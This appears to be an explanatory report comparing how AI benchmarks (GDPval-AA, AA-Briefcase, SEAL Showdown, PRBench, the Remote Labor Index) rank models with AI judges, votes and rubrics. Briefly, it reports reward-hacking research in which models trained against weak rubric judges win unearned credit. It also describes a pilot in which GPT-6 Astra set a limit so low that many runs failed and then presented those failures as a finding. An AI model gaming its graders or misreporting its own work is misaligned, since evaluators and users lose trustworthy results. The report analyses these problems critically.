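An AI judge's rankings can be checked on benchmarks with known answers, unlike win rates against professionals, which have no correct value to compare with. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five such benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, school mathematics and short factual questions. They removed the answer options from the multiple-choice questions and collected free-form answers from between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark. They then gave pairs of these answers to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, without telling it the correct answer, and had it pick the one it was more confident in. They fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the models' accuracy.

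On four of the benchmarks the two rankings were very similar, with only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the opposite order. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, 20% of pairs were in the wrong order. The judge itself answered only 4.9% of those questions correctly, so it ranked other models surprisingly well. When it marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing answers, 38% of pairs were in the wrong order. With OpenAI's o3, a judge that knew much more about the subject, marking answers one at a time worked about as well as comparing them.

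This result supports pairwise comparison when the judge may be weaker than the models it judges. The method helps less when the judge is strong. Remeli and Hardt also found one weak judge, Google's Gemma 3, that did better marking answers directly than comparing them in pairs.

In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge couldn't choose between them on correctness. A ranking based on these comparisons alone was still fairly accurate, with 16% of model pairs in the wrong order. The judge was apparently responding to features that better models' answers tend to have.

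One such feature is stopping after the final answer. Some models instead repeat themselves, for example by restating the question and answer, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. To test its effect, they took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning problems and appended the question and answer three more times to one answer in each pair. With o3 as the judge, answer A won 65% of the comparisons before the change, 29% when A contained the repetition, and 81% when B did. The repetition had no clear effect when one answer was right and the other wrong.

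Less accurate models repeated themselves more, so penalising repetition happened to improve the ranking. But a developer could stop a model from repeating itself without making its answers more accurate, and the model would then win more close comparisons. Remeli and Hardt didn't test what happens when developers optimise for the judge.

Correcting the ratings for answer length, formatting and the judge's bias toward its own model family changed the rankings only slightly. This is good evidence that such biases need not ruin a ranking, at least on questions with a right answer. Before the main analysis, Remeli and Hardt removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. This made the order easier to recover, though they report that the effect was limited.

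Professional work is harder to judge in this respect, because a judge comparing two competent stage plans or marketing reports has to choose between them on grounds other than competence. As models improve, more of GDPval-AA's comparisons will be between two competent pieces of work, and the judges' preferences will have more influence on how the top models rank.

### Panels and specialist judges

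Rotating between judges from three companies prevents any one model's preferences from deciding the whole ranking. However, Artificial Analysis uses only one judge per comparison, so the other judges can't outvote a biased one. Suppose each judge picked its own family's work in 65% of comparisons that should be even. If that judge decided a third of the comparisons, its family would win 55% overall against a model from a company with no judge on the panel. That is a lead of about 35 points, nearly four times Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Meta's Muse Wonder Full. Meta has no model on the panel, so even a modest bias of this kind could have decided first place.

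It is unclear whether GDPval-AA has such a bias. Artificial Analysis found little in Harvey LAB-AA, a related legal test in which GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 mark work against detailed rubrics. But a yes-or-no question, such as whether a memo mentions a deadline, leaves less room for taste than an overall preference does. Even a panel without favouritism can disagree with specialists, because all three models may miss the same problem.

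In Harvey's research, human experts comparing two comprehensive legal answers often based their preference on whether one contained hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements. Rubric marking had missed this because the original test's main score was the share of rubric criteria met, and an answer could meet those criteria while also containing an invented fact.

Artificial Analysis and Harvey therefore added a separate check. One AI judge lists statements that seem to contradict the source documents or have no basis in them, and quotes the evidence. A second judge reviews each flagged statement and confirms or dismisses the finding. A deliverable with even one serious hallucination now scores zero on the task. The check covers only the facts in the case file, so a lawyer would still have to verify that the deliverable cites statutes and court decisions correctly.

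Having experts compare some of the work and explain their choices is a good use of a small amount of their time. The evaluator can then give the model judge specific instructions to look for what it missed. The evaluator couldn't tell what needs fixing from a single agreement figure, such as the 65.7% for OpenAI's grader.

### From GDPval-AA to AA-Briefcase

In June 2026, GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the Intelligence Index, at 20%. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index but still publishes its ratings separately. The most likely reason is that the tasks are public. Artificial Analysis had said in September that it wanted longer, more realistic tasks and more private test sets, and by October 60% of the index relied on private tests or answers.

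Its main test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks from four simulated projects in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry. Each project lasts several weeks and comes with many emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and spreadsheets, some of which contradict one another. This addresses one of GDPval's main weaknesses, its unusually complete briefings. But the model still works alone, can't ask questions, and does each task in a separate run.

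AA-Briefcase grades each deliverable in three ways:

- A rubric of pass-or-fail checks covers whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files and reached the right conclusions.
- A pairwise comparison on analytical quality asks which of two submissions is more thorough and better supported.
- A second pairwise comparison asks which submission looks more professional.

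Artificial Analysis designed this combination to expose work that looks polished but is wrong, which GDPval's single verdict can't do.

To put the rubric results on the same scale as the verdicts, Artificial Analysis turns them into artificial matches, in which a fixed rule decides the winner without a judge. It then fits ratings to these matches and to the two sets of verdicts, and combines them into one rating. If the rule depends only on which model did better, a model that passes 80% of the checks gets the same win over one that passes 79% as over one that passes 20%. The rubric pass rate is therefore useful alongside the combined rating for readers who care about correctness.

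In June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on AA-Briefcase, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks. At about the same time, Claude Fable 5's GDPval-AA rating implied that it would almost always beat a professional. The two benchmarks use different tasks, and AA-Briefcase has no human score for comparison, so professionals might also miss some of the criteria. Still, the contrast shows that a high relative rating is weak evidence that the work is complete.

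The rubric judge receives the submission but not the source files it cites. Its instructions are to check that citations are present, specific and properly formed, not that the sources support the claims. A made-up figure with a convincing citation could therefore pass unless the rubric states the correct figure.

In the latest standings, different models lead GDPval-AA and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*. The table compares six models at their highest listed settings. The two scales have different anchors, so only the gaps between scores in the same column are meaningful.

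| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | 1,796 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | 1,729 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | 1,672 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,838 | 1,811 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,830 | 1,781 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1,809 | 1,685 |

Kimi is almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 on GDPval-AA, but on AA-Briefcase it ranks 12th, 124 points behind Opus. The private tasks, the messier files and the rubric could each explain part of the difference. AA-Briefcase is more relevant to a buyer who needs help with long, disorganised projects, but GDPval-AA covers a much wider range of occupations.

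AA-Briefcase's intervals are about ten points either way, less than half as wide as GDPval-AA's. But all 91 tasks come from four projects, so the intervals understate the uncertainty in applying the ratings to other work. Adding a fifth project, in hospital administration for example, could rank the models differently.

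## How the SEAL leaderboards rank models: votes and rubrics

AA-Briefcase combines a checklist with side-by-side comparisons. Scale AI did something similar in 2024 on three of the four original SEAL leaderboards, where graders marked each answer against yes-or-no criteria and then compared it with another model's answer. Scale AI later separated the two methods. SEAL Showdown ranks models by users' votes, while the Professional Reasoning Benchmark (PRBench) marks answers in law and finance against rubrics.

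### The four original leaderboards

| Leaderboard | Prompts | What graders did | Published score | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,000 | Marked criteria, then compared two answers | Rating from the comparisons | March 2025 |
| Spanish | 1,000 | Marked criteria, then compared two answers | Rating from the comparisons | March 2025 |
| Instruction following | 1,054 | Marked 12 criteria, then compared two answers | Mark out of 100 | January 2025 |
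| Mathematics | 1,000 | Picked out each model's final answer | Percentage correct | January 2025 |

The coding graders had experience in software or data science. According to Scale Labs' *Coding*, they recorded whether each answer followed the prompt, was correct, ran efficiently and was easy to read, and they had to explain every "no". They also had to compile and run any code that wasn't trivial. They then compared the two answers on a seven-point scale. Three graders did this separately for each pair of answers. Checking the answers before comparing them makes sense, because graders who have seen a program crash are less likely to prefer it for its neat comments.

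Scale Labs' *Spanish* confirms that only the side-by-side verdicts determined the ranking. The coding scores, which range from 598 to 1,237, are evidently ratings of the same kind. Scale AI's *Methodology* explains that the company reduced each verdict to a win, loss or tie and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, counting a tie as half a win. A much better answer therefore counted the same as a slightly better one.

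The scores on the instruction-following leaderboard are probably marks for the 12 criteria, although Scale Labs' *Instruction Following* doesn't give the formula. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reported that this leaderboard also ranked models by comparison, but in an early version of Scale AI's *Leaderboards*, all 13 models scored between 66.78 and 90.35. If ties count as half a win, the win rates of models compared with one another equally often average 50%, so they can't all be above 66%.

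The mathematics leaderboard used no side-by-side comparison. Its problems were at the level of a fifth-grade exam, and Scale Labs' *Math* says that people picked out the final answers so that models wouldn't lose marks for wordy or unusual formatting. Side-by-side comparison therefore decided two of the four rankings, coding and Spanish.

Scale AI's ranking rule accounts for uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose 95% intervals lie entirely above its own. Under this rule, eight models rated between 1,083 and 1,137 on the last version of the coding leaderboard should share second place. The published list instead numbers them from 2 to 9, suggesting an order that the data don't support.

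### How SEAL Showdown collects votes

The voters on SEAL Showdown are contributors to Outlier, a Scale AI platform. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) explains that they get free access to leading models through an app called Playground, which they can use however they like. The app occasionally asks them to compare two answers, but they can skip the request or opt out altogether.

According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a user chatting with one model sees its next answer beside a second model's, with both names hidden. The user can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winning model. When choosing the second model, the software favours pairs with few votes or uncertain results, so that popular models don't take up most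 of the comparisons.

Most of the conversations are ordinary. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning problems 4.0%. An AI model rated most prompts as answerable with a high-school or undergraduate education. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer.

The ranking uses a Bradley-Terry model with Llama 4 Maverick's score fixed at 1,000 points. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led with 1,112.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,093.6, while o4-mini came last of 13 with 993.1. Those ratings imply that GPT-5 Chat would beat o4-mini in only about two-thirds of votes.

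### Adjusting the votes for style

Showdown's voters liked long answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival (roughly 1,500 English words) won 67% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. Scale AI therefore adds a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula. In rating points, the adjusted formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s)/400))

Here s is the advantage that A gets from differences in length, formatting and loading time. Scale AI estimates the effect of each feature from the votes, and also allows for any advantage that the model already in the conversation has. If A's longer answers give it a 50-point advantage over B and A wins 57% of the votes, the two models get the same rating, because a 50-point advantage alone would produce a 57% win rate.

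The adjustment moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth in the first ranking, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. But it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove some of the credit when a longer answer wins by covering an exception that the shorter one missed. The loading-time term has the same problem. Voters preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but some slower answers may have been better. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a buyer who wants to discount presentation, but both versions are worth checking when choosing a chat assistant for general use.

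### Votes by country, age and profession

At launch, users could view the rankings by country, education, age and language. Gu reported that the voters came from 200 professional domains and promised a breakdown by profession "soon". The technical report gives no results by profession.

The voters have a median age of 31, and 89% have a college education or are working towards a degree. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Scale AI states that more than half hold an advanced or professional degree, but this seems too high because its "professional" category, which makes up 35% of users, includes people with a bachelor's degree who work in a professional field.

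Gu reported that ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude on other continents, while Gemini joined them in first place in Africa, in Oceania and among users over 50. These are some of the smallest groups. Africa has 8.6% of users, Oceania has 2.1%, and people aged 55 and over make up 7.4%. Smaller groups usually have fewer votes and wider intervals, and under Scale AI's rule wider intervals let more models share a rank. Gemini's shared first places could therefore reflect a shortage of votes as much as a difference in taste.

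Showdown may no longer be running. In about May 2026, Scale Labs still showed its ranking, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,070.56 points after 45,500 votes and GPT-5.2 Chat less than a point behind. By September, Scale Labs had removed the ranking from its home page, and in October it wasn't on the *Leaderboards* page either. Scale Labs hasn't announced a closure on either page, but it's safest for a buyer to treat any Showdown rating as a result from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

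### What a lawyer's vote can show

A lawyer chatting with a model might ask whether the deadline for suing on a client's claim has passed. One answer gives the correct date in two sentences, while the other fills a page with headings and exceptions but counts from the wrong event. The lawyer may well vote for the longer answer, because it looks thorough and they can vote without checking the date. A lawyer who spends an hour on a GDPval comparison is much more likely to look up the rule, and has to justify the verdict in writing.

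But the lawyer in the chat needed an answer, and they know things about the client that a test would leave out. They will notice if a model ignores a fact from earlier in the conversation or explains what every lawyer already knows. Votes also cover the small questions that fill much of a working day. GDPval's long, fully briefed tasks can't show how well a model answers a hurried question.

Votes are therefore better evidence of which model lawyers would like to use as an assistant while they work, but hour-long comparisons are much better evidence of which model should draft a memo that someone will rely on.

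Even a ranking based only on lawyers' votes would mix legal work with recipes and travel plans. To find out what lawyers think of legal answers, Scale AI would have to select votes by both profession and topic. It probably could, since it verifies users' professions and has an AI model that sorts prompts by subject. However, its privacy rule excludes any group of fewer than 100 users, which might rule out smaller specialities such as tax litigation.

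### How PRBench's experts write their rubrics

PRBench, which Scale AI introduced in November 2025, uses lists of criteria instead of votes. It has 500 tasks in law and 600 in finance, with 19,356 criteria, or about 18 per task. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals to write them. The law professionals had a law degree, and the finance professionals had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience.

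PRBench tests the advice a model gives in a chat rather than finished files, which GDPval tests. The experts wrote questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would really ask, and they wrote almost half of the legal questions from a non-expert's point of view. About 30% of the tasks are multi-turn conversations, in which the rubric applies only to the last answer.

For each criterion, the expert first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a weight within that level. A second expert reviewed the task, and software checked that the criteria were objective and self-contained. Finally, experts who hadn't written the task went through the criteria one by one and agreed with 93.9% of them.

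That is a good result for the criteria on the list, but a reviewer who approves 17 sensible criteria may not notice that another is missing. A better check would be to have another expert answer the question without seeing the rubric, then look for important points in that answer that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Working out one score

One of PRBench's finance tasks starts with a question about the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the net cash it would need to pay out over 30 days of stress. The user wants to keep the ratio above the legal minimum after a market shock without being forced to sell assets. The table shows the first five criteria and the points a hypothetical answer would earn.

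| Criterion | Weight | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the ratio correctly | +10 | 10 |
| Defines a single point of failure to use throughout | +10 | 0 |
| Gives at least three numerical early-warning triggers | +10 | 10 |
| Names all four steps to take after a warning | +10 | 0 |
| Gives at least two ways to adjust the timing of payments | +7 | 7 |
| Total | 47 | 27 |

The score for a task is

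score = (sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of the positive weights)

On these five criteria, the answer scores 27/47, or 0.57. As with the lease memos, faults with negative weights reduce the points earned but not the total available. A task's score can therefore be negative, but a model's overall score, the average over all tasks, can't go below zero.

If the answer named only three of the four steps, it would get no credit for them, and adding the fourth would raise its score from 0.57 to 0.79. Under PRBench's guidelines, experts should test one thing per criterion, so four separate criteria would have followed the guidelines more closely and given partial credit.

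The answer in this example misses two critically important criteria and still earns more than half the points, which shows why an average score is hard to interpret. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this a general weakness of weighted sums, because an answer can make up for a critical omission by meeting easier criteria. An evaluator could reduce the problem by also publishing the share of answers that meet every critical criterion.

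### How well the model judge applies the criteria

A small OpenAI model from 2025, o4-mini, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To choose it, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several AI models mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged 0.60 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.59 between the two experts. GPT-4.1 did about as well as o4-mini but cost more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse.

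A kappa of 0.6 is higher than the rough estimates of 0.29 to 0.42 for GDPval's experts. This is expected, because deciding whether an answer defines a ratio correctly is easier than deciding which of two reports is better. The higher kappa doesn't show that the final ranking is more accurate, since the two experts would also agree closely on whether an answer covers a list of unimportant points.

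The judge may also have become less suitable since the test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers train a model to earn high rubric marks from an AI judge, using three stronger models to recheck the marks. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three rejected 39% of the newly earned credits in medicine at first and 65% by the end of training. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

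In about a third of the cases where judges wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. A judge could easily make this mistake with the criterion about four liquidity steps. Judges also gave credit for points the answer only implied, or for text on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test o4-mini, but o4-mini now marks much newer models than the two in its original check. Scale AI should repeat that check with experts and current models.

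### What models miss, and how scores have changed

The models in the first evaluation did best at following instructions and giving practical advice. They did worse at showing how they reached their conclusions, dealing with missing information and covering the finer points of the field. Some made wrong legal or financial judgments, while others reached a correct conclusion but left out part of the reasoning. Missing reasoning matters because a supervising lawyer has to reconstruct the argument before relying on it.

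Scores on individual groups of criteria can also show weaknesses that an overall score would hide. On a group about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. Those two scores would be more useful to a firm that does cross-border tax work than the general legal ranking. On the harder legal tasks, web search raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Akyürek and colleagues think some models relied too much on what they found instead of answering the question.

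In November 2025, the best scores on the full set of tasks were 0.50 in law and 0.51 in finance. On the hardest half, they were 0.37 and 0.39. By October 2026, the best scores on the full set had reached 61.56 in law and 59.54 in finance, out of 100. Muse Spark 1.3 led in both fields. Its developer, Meta, has invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, according to Bloomberg. The same model scores 61.23 on a newer legal ranking from Scale Labs.

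| Model | PRBench law |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.33 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 49.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 48.97 |
| GPT-5 | 48.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.32 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 43.08 |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on the very difficult GDPx tasks in late November, yet it is almost six points behind GPT-5, which is more than a year older. Claude Fable 5.2 is almost ten points behind Fable 5.1, though it ran at a lower effort setting. Scale Labs doesn't explain these results. The newer models may give shorter, more selective answers, which lose points for every listed item they leave out, or they may be worse at this kind of advice. Experts would have to compare the answers directly to tell which explanation is right.

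The published intervals understate the uncertainty in the scores, so they can't settle small differences between models. GPT-5's interval is just ±0.03 points. The original evaluation ran each model three times and based its intervals on those runs, which would explain why they are so small. They don't account for the choice of questions. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, 500 tasks give an interval of about ±2.2 points for its average. The six-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra is probably real for questions and marking of this kind, but the differences among Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra are too small to rank them.

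### Where rubrics and comparisons disagree

In Scale AI's data, votes and rubrics rank some models very differently. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and GPT-5 Pro led PRBench at launch. That same month, GPT-5 at high effort tied for last among 22 models on Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*. It did better there at medium effort and better still at low effort. Claude Opus 4.1 showed the opposite pattern. It ranked near the top of Showdown but scored only 34.00 on PRBench's legal tasks.

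Casual voting doesn't fully explain GPT-5's poor result. Scale AI also asked people to write prompts specifically to test GPT-5 against other models, and it lost to 11 of 12 opponents. Against Claude Opus 4.1, it won 26% of comparisons, excluding ties.

Even so, these results don't show which method is right. Showdown's prompts are mostly everyday requests, while PRBench's are difficult professional questions, so GPT-5 could do poorly in everyday chats and still give the most complete legal advice. A fair test would have lawyers compare answers to PRBench's questions. The attorneys who graded BigLaw Bench answers both ways ranked them much more accurately when comparing them, but those answers were designed to differ in quality.

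Mahmoud and colleagues offer more direct evidence of what rubrics miss. They trained a small model to score well on medical and science rubrics, with a strong judge grading its answers. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric and the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics rewarded answers for including particular points but didn't stop the model from adding errors and padding around them.

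PRBench should be less vulnerable to this because its rubrics include negative weights for faults, which the rubrics in the experiment lacked. But an expert writing a rubric can only penalise the mistakes they expect, so a model may lose no points for inventing a court decision, as happened with hallucinations in Harvey's research. An expert comparing two answers can penalise the invention if they notice it.

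In a comparison, by contrast, one answer wins even when both are unsafe, as with the lease memos. A model could therefore lead a ranking without ever giving advice that is safe to follow.

For professional work, an evaluator can combine votes and rubrics by turning the reasons experts repeatedly give for their preferences into criteria and marking the critical ones separately. Experts need to repeat the comparisons when new models arrive, since those models may make new kinds of mistakes. The evaluator can then use the rubrics for most of the routine marking, while experts spend their time finding what the rubrics lack.

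The comparisons can also provide a little information about absolute quality. Showdown lets voters choose "both good" or "both bad", but its ranking counts either choice as a tie. An evaluator who offers the same options should publish how often graders choose each one, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a model's ties were between good responses or bad ones.

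## Adding a pass standard: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index directly measures how often AI work is good enough for a client to accept. Scale AI released it in October 2025 with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, and a year later the best model met it on 21.25%.

### Real jobs from a freelance market

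Scale AI chose freelance work because each job is self-contained and comes with a brief, a price and a finished deliverable. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They rejected more than half of the 550 projects they collected this way and added a few dozen from other sources, for a final set of 240.

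In one project, a client supplied a scanned floor plan of an apartment, photographs and some measurements. The freelancer had to produce a clean plan to scale, six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs with realistic images (renders) of each. The AI agent gets the same brief and files, plus an instruction not to ask questions.

The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500. The freelancers reported these figures, and some of the prices are estimates of what the work would cost to redo.

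The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Video, 3D modelling and computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, game development, audio and architecture are among the largest. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team, contact with the client or a long wait for results. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, so the index probably understates how much of all freelance work AI can do. They excluded most legal work because of privacy concerns.

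### The question put to evaluators

An evaluator reads the brief, studies the freelancer's deliverable and then inspects the AI's. The evaluator knows which is which, and chooses one of three verdicts:

1. The AI deliverable doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is of significantly lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
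3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall than the freelancer's.

The automation rate is the share of projects with a majority verdict of 2 or 3. If the freelancer's work has small flaws, evaluators must forgive similar ones in the AI's. They may stop and fail a project as soon as they find a critical flaw. They had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 minutes on average, much less time than GDPval's graders took.

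As worded, the three verdicts don't cover work that is worse than the reference but still acceptable. For example, the AI's bathroom images might be plainer than the freelancer's, but the client could still use them. An evaluator who fails them is applying a stricter test than acceptance, so the automation rate may miss some usable work.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval, but agreement was easier to reach because almost every deliverable failed. If two evaluators each passed 3% of deliverables at random, they would agree 94.2% of the time. The 94.4% figure shows that evaluators agreed most of the work was unacceptable, but it is hardly any evidence that they agreed on which few deliverables should pass.

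Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, which could only lower the pass rate. They also rechecked 50 random comparisons and found no deliverables that evaluators had wrongly failed. With a sample that small, the true share of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at the time. The launch results show that the agents failed most projects, but not whether the best agent's true pass rate was nearer 2% or 8%.

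### Why a rating can climb while the automation rate stays flat

To measure progress below the pass mark, evaluators also compare the work of two AI agents, with the freelancer's deliverable for reference. They judge which agent's work is closer to what a client would accept and which is better overall. The work closer to acceptable wins, unless both agents pass, in which case the better work overall wins. Mazeika and colleagues fit Elo ratings to these judgments and to the comparisons with freelancers, whose rating they fix at 1,000.

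| Agent, October 2025 | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | 436 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 |

If a client requests an eight-minute video, an old model might produce only eight seconds, while its successor produces all eight minutes with a robotic voice-over. The client would reject both, but the successor would win the comparison. Enough wins like this would put the successor's rating far above the old model's, even though both could have an automation rate of zero.

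The rating is therefore better for detecting early progress, and the automation rate is better for deciding whether to hand over a job. As with GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, the rating makes AI look better against humans than direct comparison does. Manus's 509 points correspond to an expected win rate of 5.6% against freelancers, more than twice the share of comparisons it actually won or tied.

Evaluators agreed on 56.9% of the comparisons between agents, compared with about 33% expected from random choice among three options. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

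### How the work failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons into four kinds of fault. One deliverable could have several.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some agents drew childlike pictures from basic shapes, and one house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, particularly when checking meant looking at a building model or playing a game. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

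The projects that agents completed were also cheap. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only $1,720, or 1.2%, of the total value of $143,991.

### From six projects to 51

| Model | Reported by | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
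| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 17.92% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 20.83% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 21.25% | 51 |

Scale Labs' October scores are the latest available. Claude Fable 5's score was provisional at first. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported it as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model.

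Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. Treating the projects as a random sample gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 95% interval of about 16% to 26%. It leads GPT-6 Astra by a single project, so the order of the top two is not statistically meaningful. The rise from six passes to 51 is far too large to be due to chance.

Better models may not account for all of that rise, because the agents' working conditions also improved. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a newer setup for the models reported in July, which allowed up to 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. The agents worked on a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The centre doesn't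 report running an older model under these conditions, so the setup's share of the rise is unknown. The larger budget also matters to a buyer, since $150 is three-quarters of the median project's price.

The centre also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's pass threshold so that the judge and the human evaluators passed about the same share of four earlier models' combined deliverables, roughly 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

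In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge that doesn't open the 3D model will miss this. So an AI judge can rank AI models well and still pass far too much of their work.

### Why the rate is so far below GDPval's

Three OpenAI models have scores on both tests.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Automation rate |
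|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.25% |

The GDPval score rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, while the automation rate rose by less than one point (two projects). OpenAI published no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison can't include the current leaders.

GDPval's question and the index's should set a similar standard. Both scores count an AI deliverable as a success if it is as good as the human's. Mazeika and colleagues also kept only projects in which the freelancer's work was acceptable, so an AI deliverable that equals it should be acceptable too. If evaluators applied both questions perfectly to the same work, the two scores should be close.

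The Remote Labor Index tests very different work from GDPval. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and it excludes tasks that need proprietary software. Many projects in the index require a 3D model, an animation or a working game, often in several file formats that must match one another. For these, agents have to operate specialist programs, which the Center for AI Safety considers one of their weakest skills. Work with the faults found in the launch results would lose a comparison under either question. Agents delivered corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of cases, whereas GDPval's graders cited unusable files for only about 1% of samples. The two projects classified faults differently, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

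Length is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the newer models did no worse on the index's long projects than on its short ones. The median project does take more than twice as long as the median task in GDPval's gold subset, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates fell on longer tasks. But the newer models still fail at transcribing music, which takes a skilled person little time, and they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

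The grading may still account for part of the gap. GDPval's graders are specialists who see unlabelled work, whereas the index's evaluators are a mix of trained workers and subject experts who know which deliverable is the AI's. They have also studied a list of common AI failures and can stop at the first critical flaw. An evaluator looking for a reason to reject a floor plan may find a flaw that a grader choosing between two plans would overlook.

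Research by Epoch AI shows that judgments of the same work can differ greatly depending on the question asked. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the organisation's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the rubric items, yet the organisation would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

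The 65% is a share of criteria, so this result is not direct evidence about pairwise comparison. Hong and colleagues had also removed a chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably, so the lack of any passes is partly due to which tasks they kept.

The kind of work probably explains most of the gap in scores between the two tests, and the grading explains a smaller part. The published scores aren't enough to confirm this, because the tests differ in their tasks, their graders and the question the graders answer.

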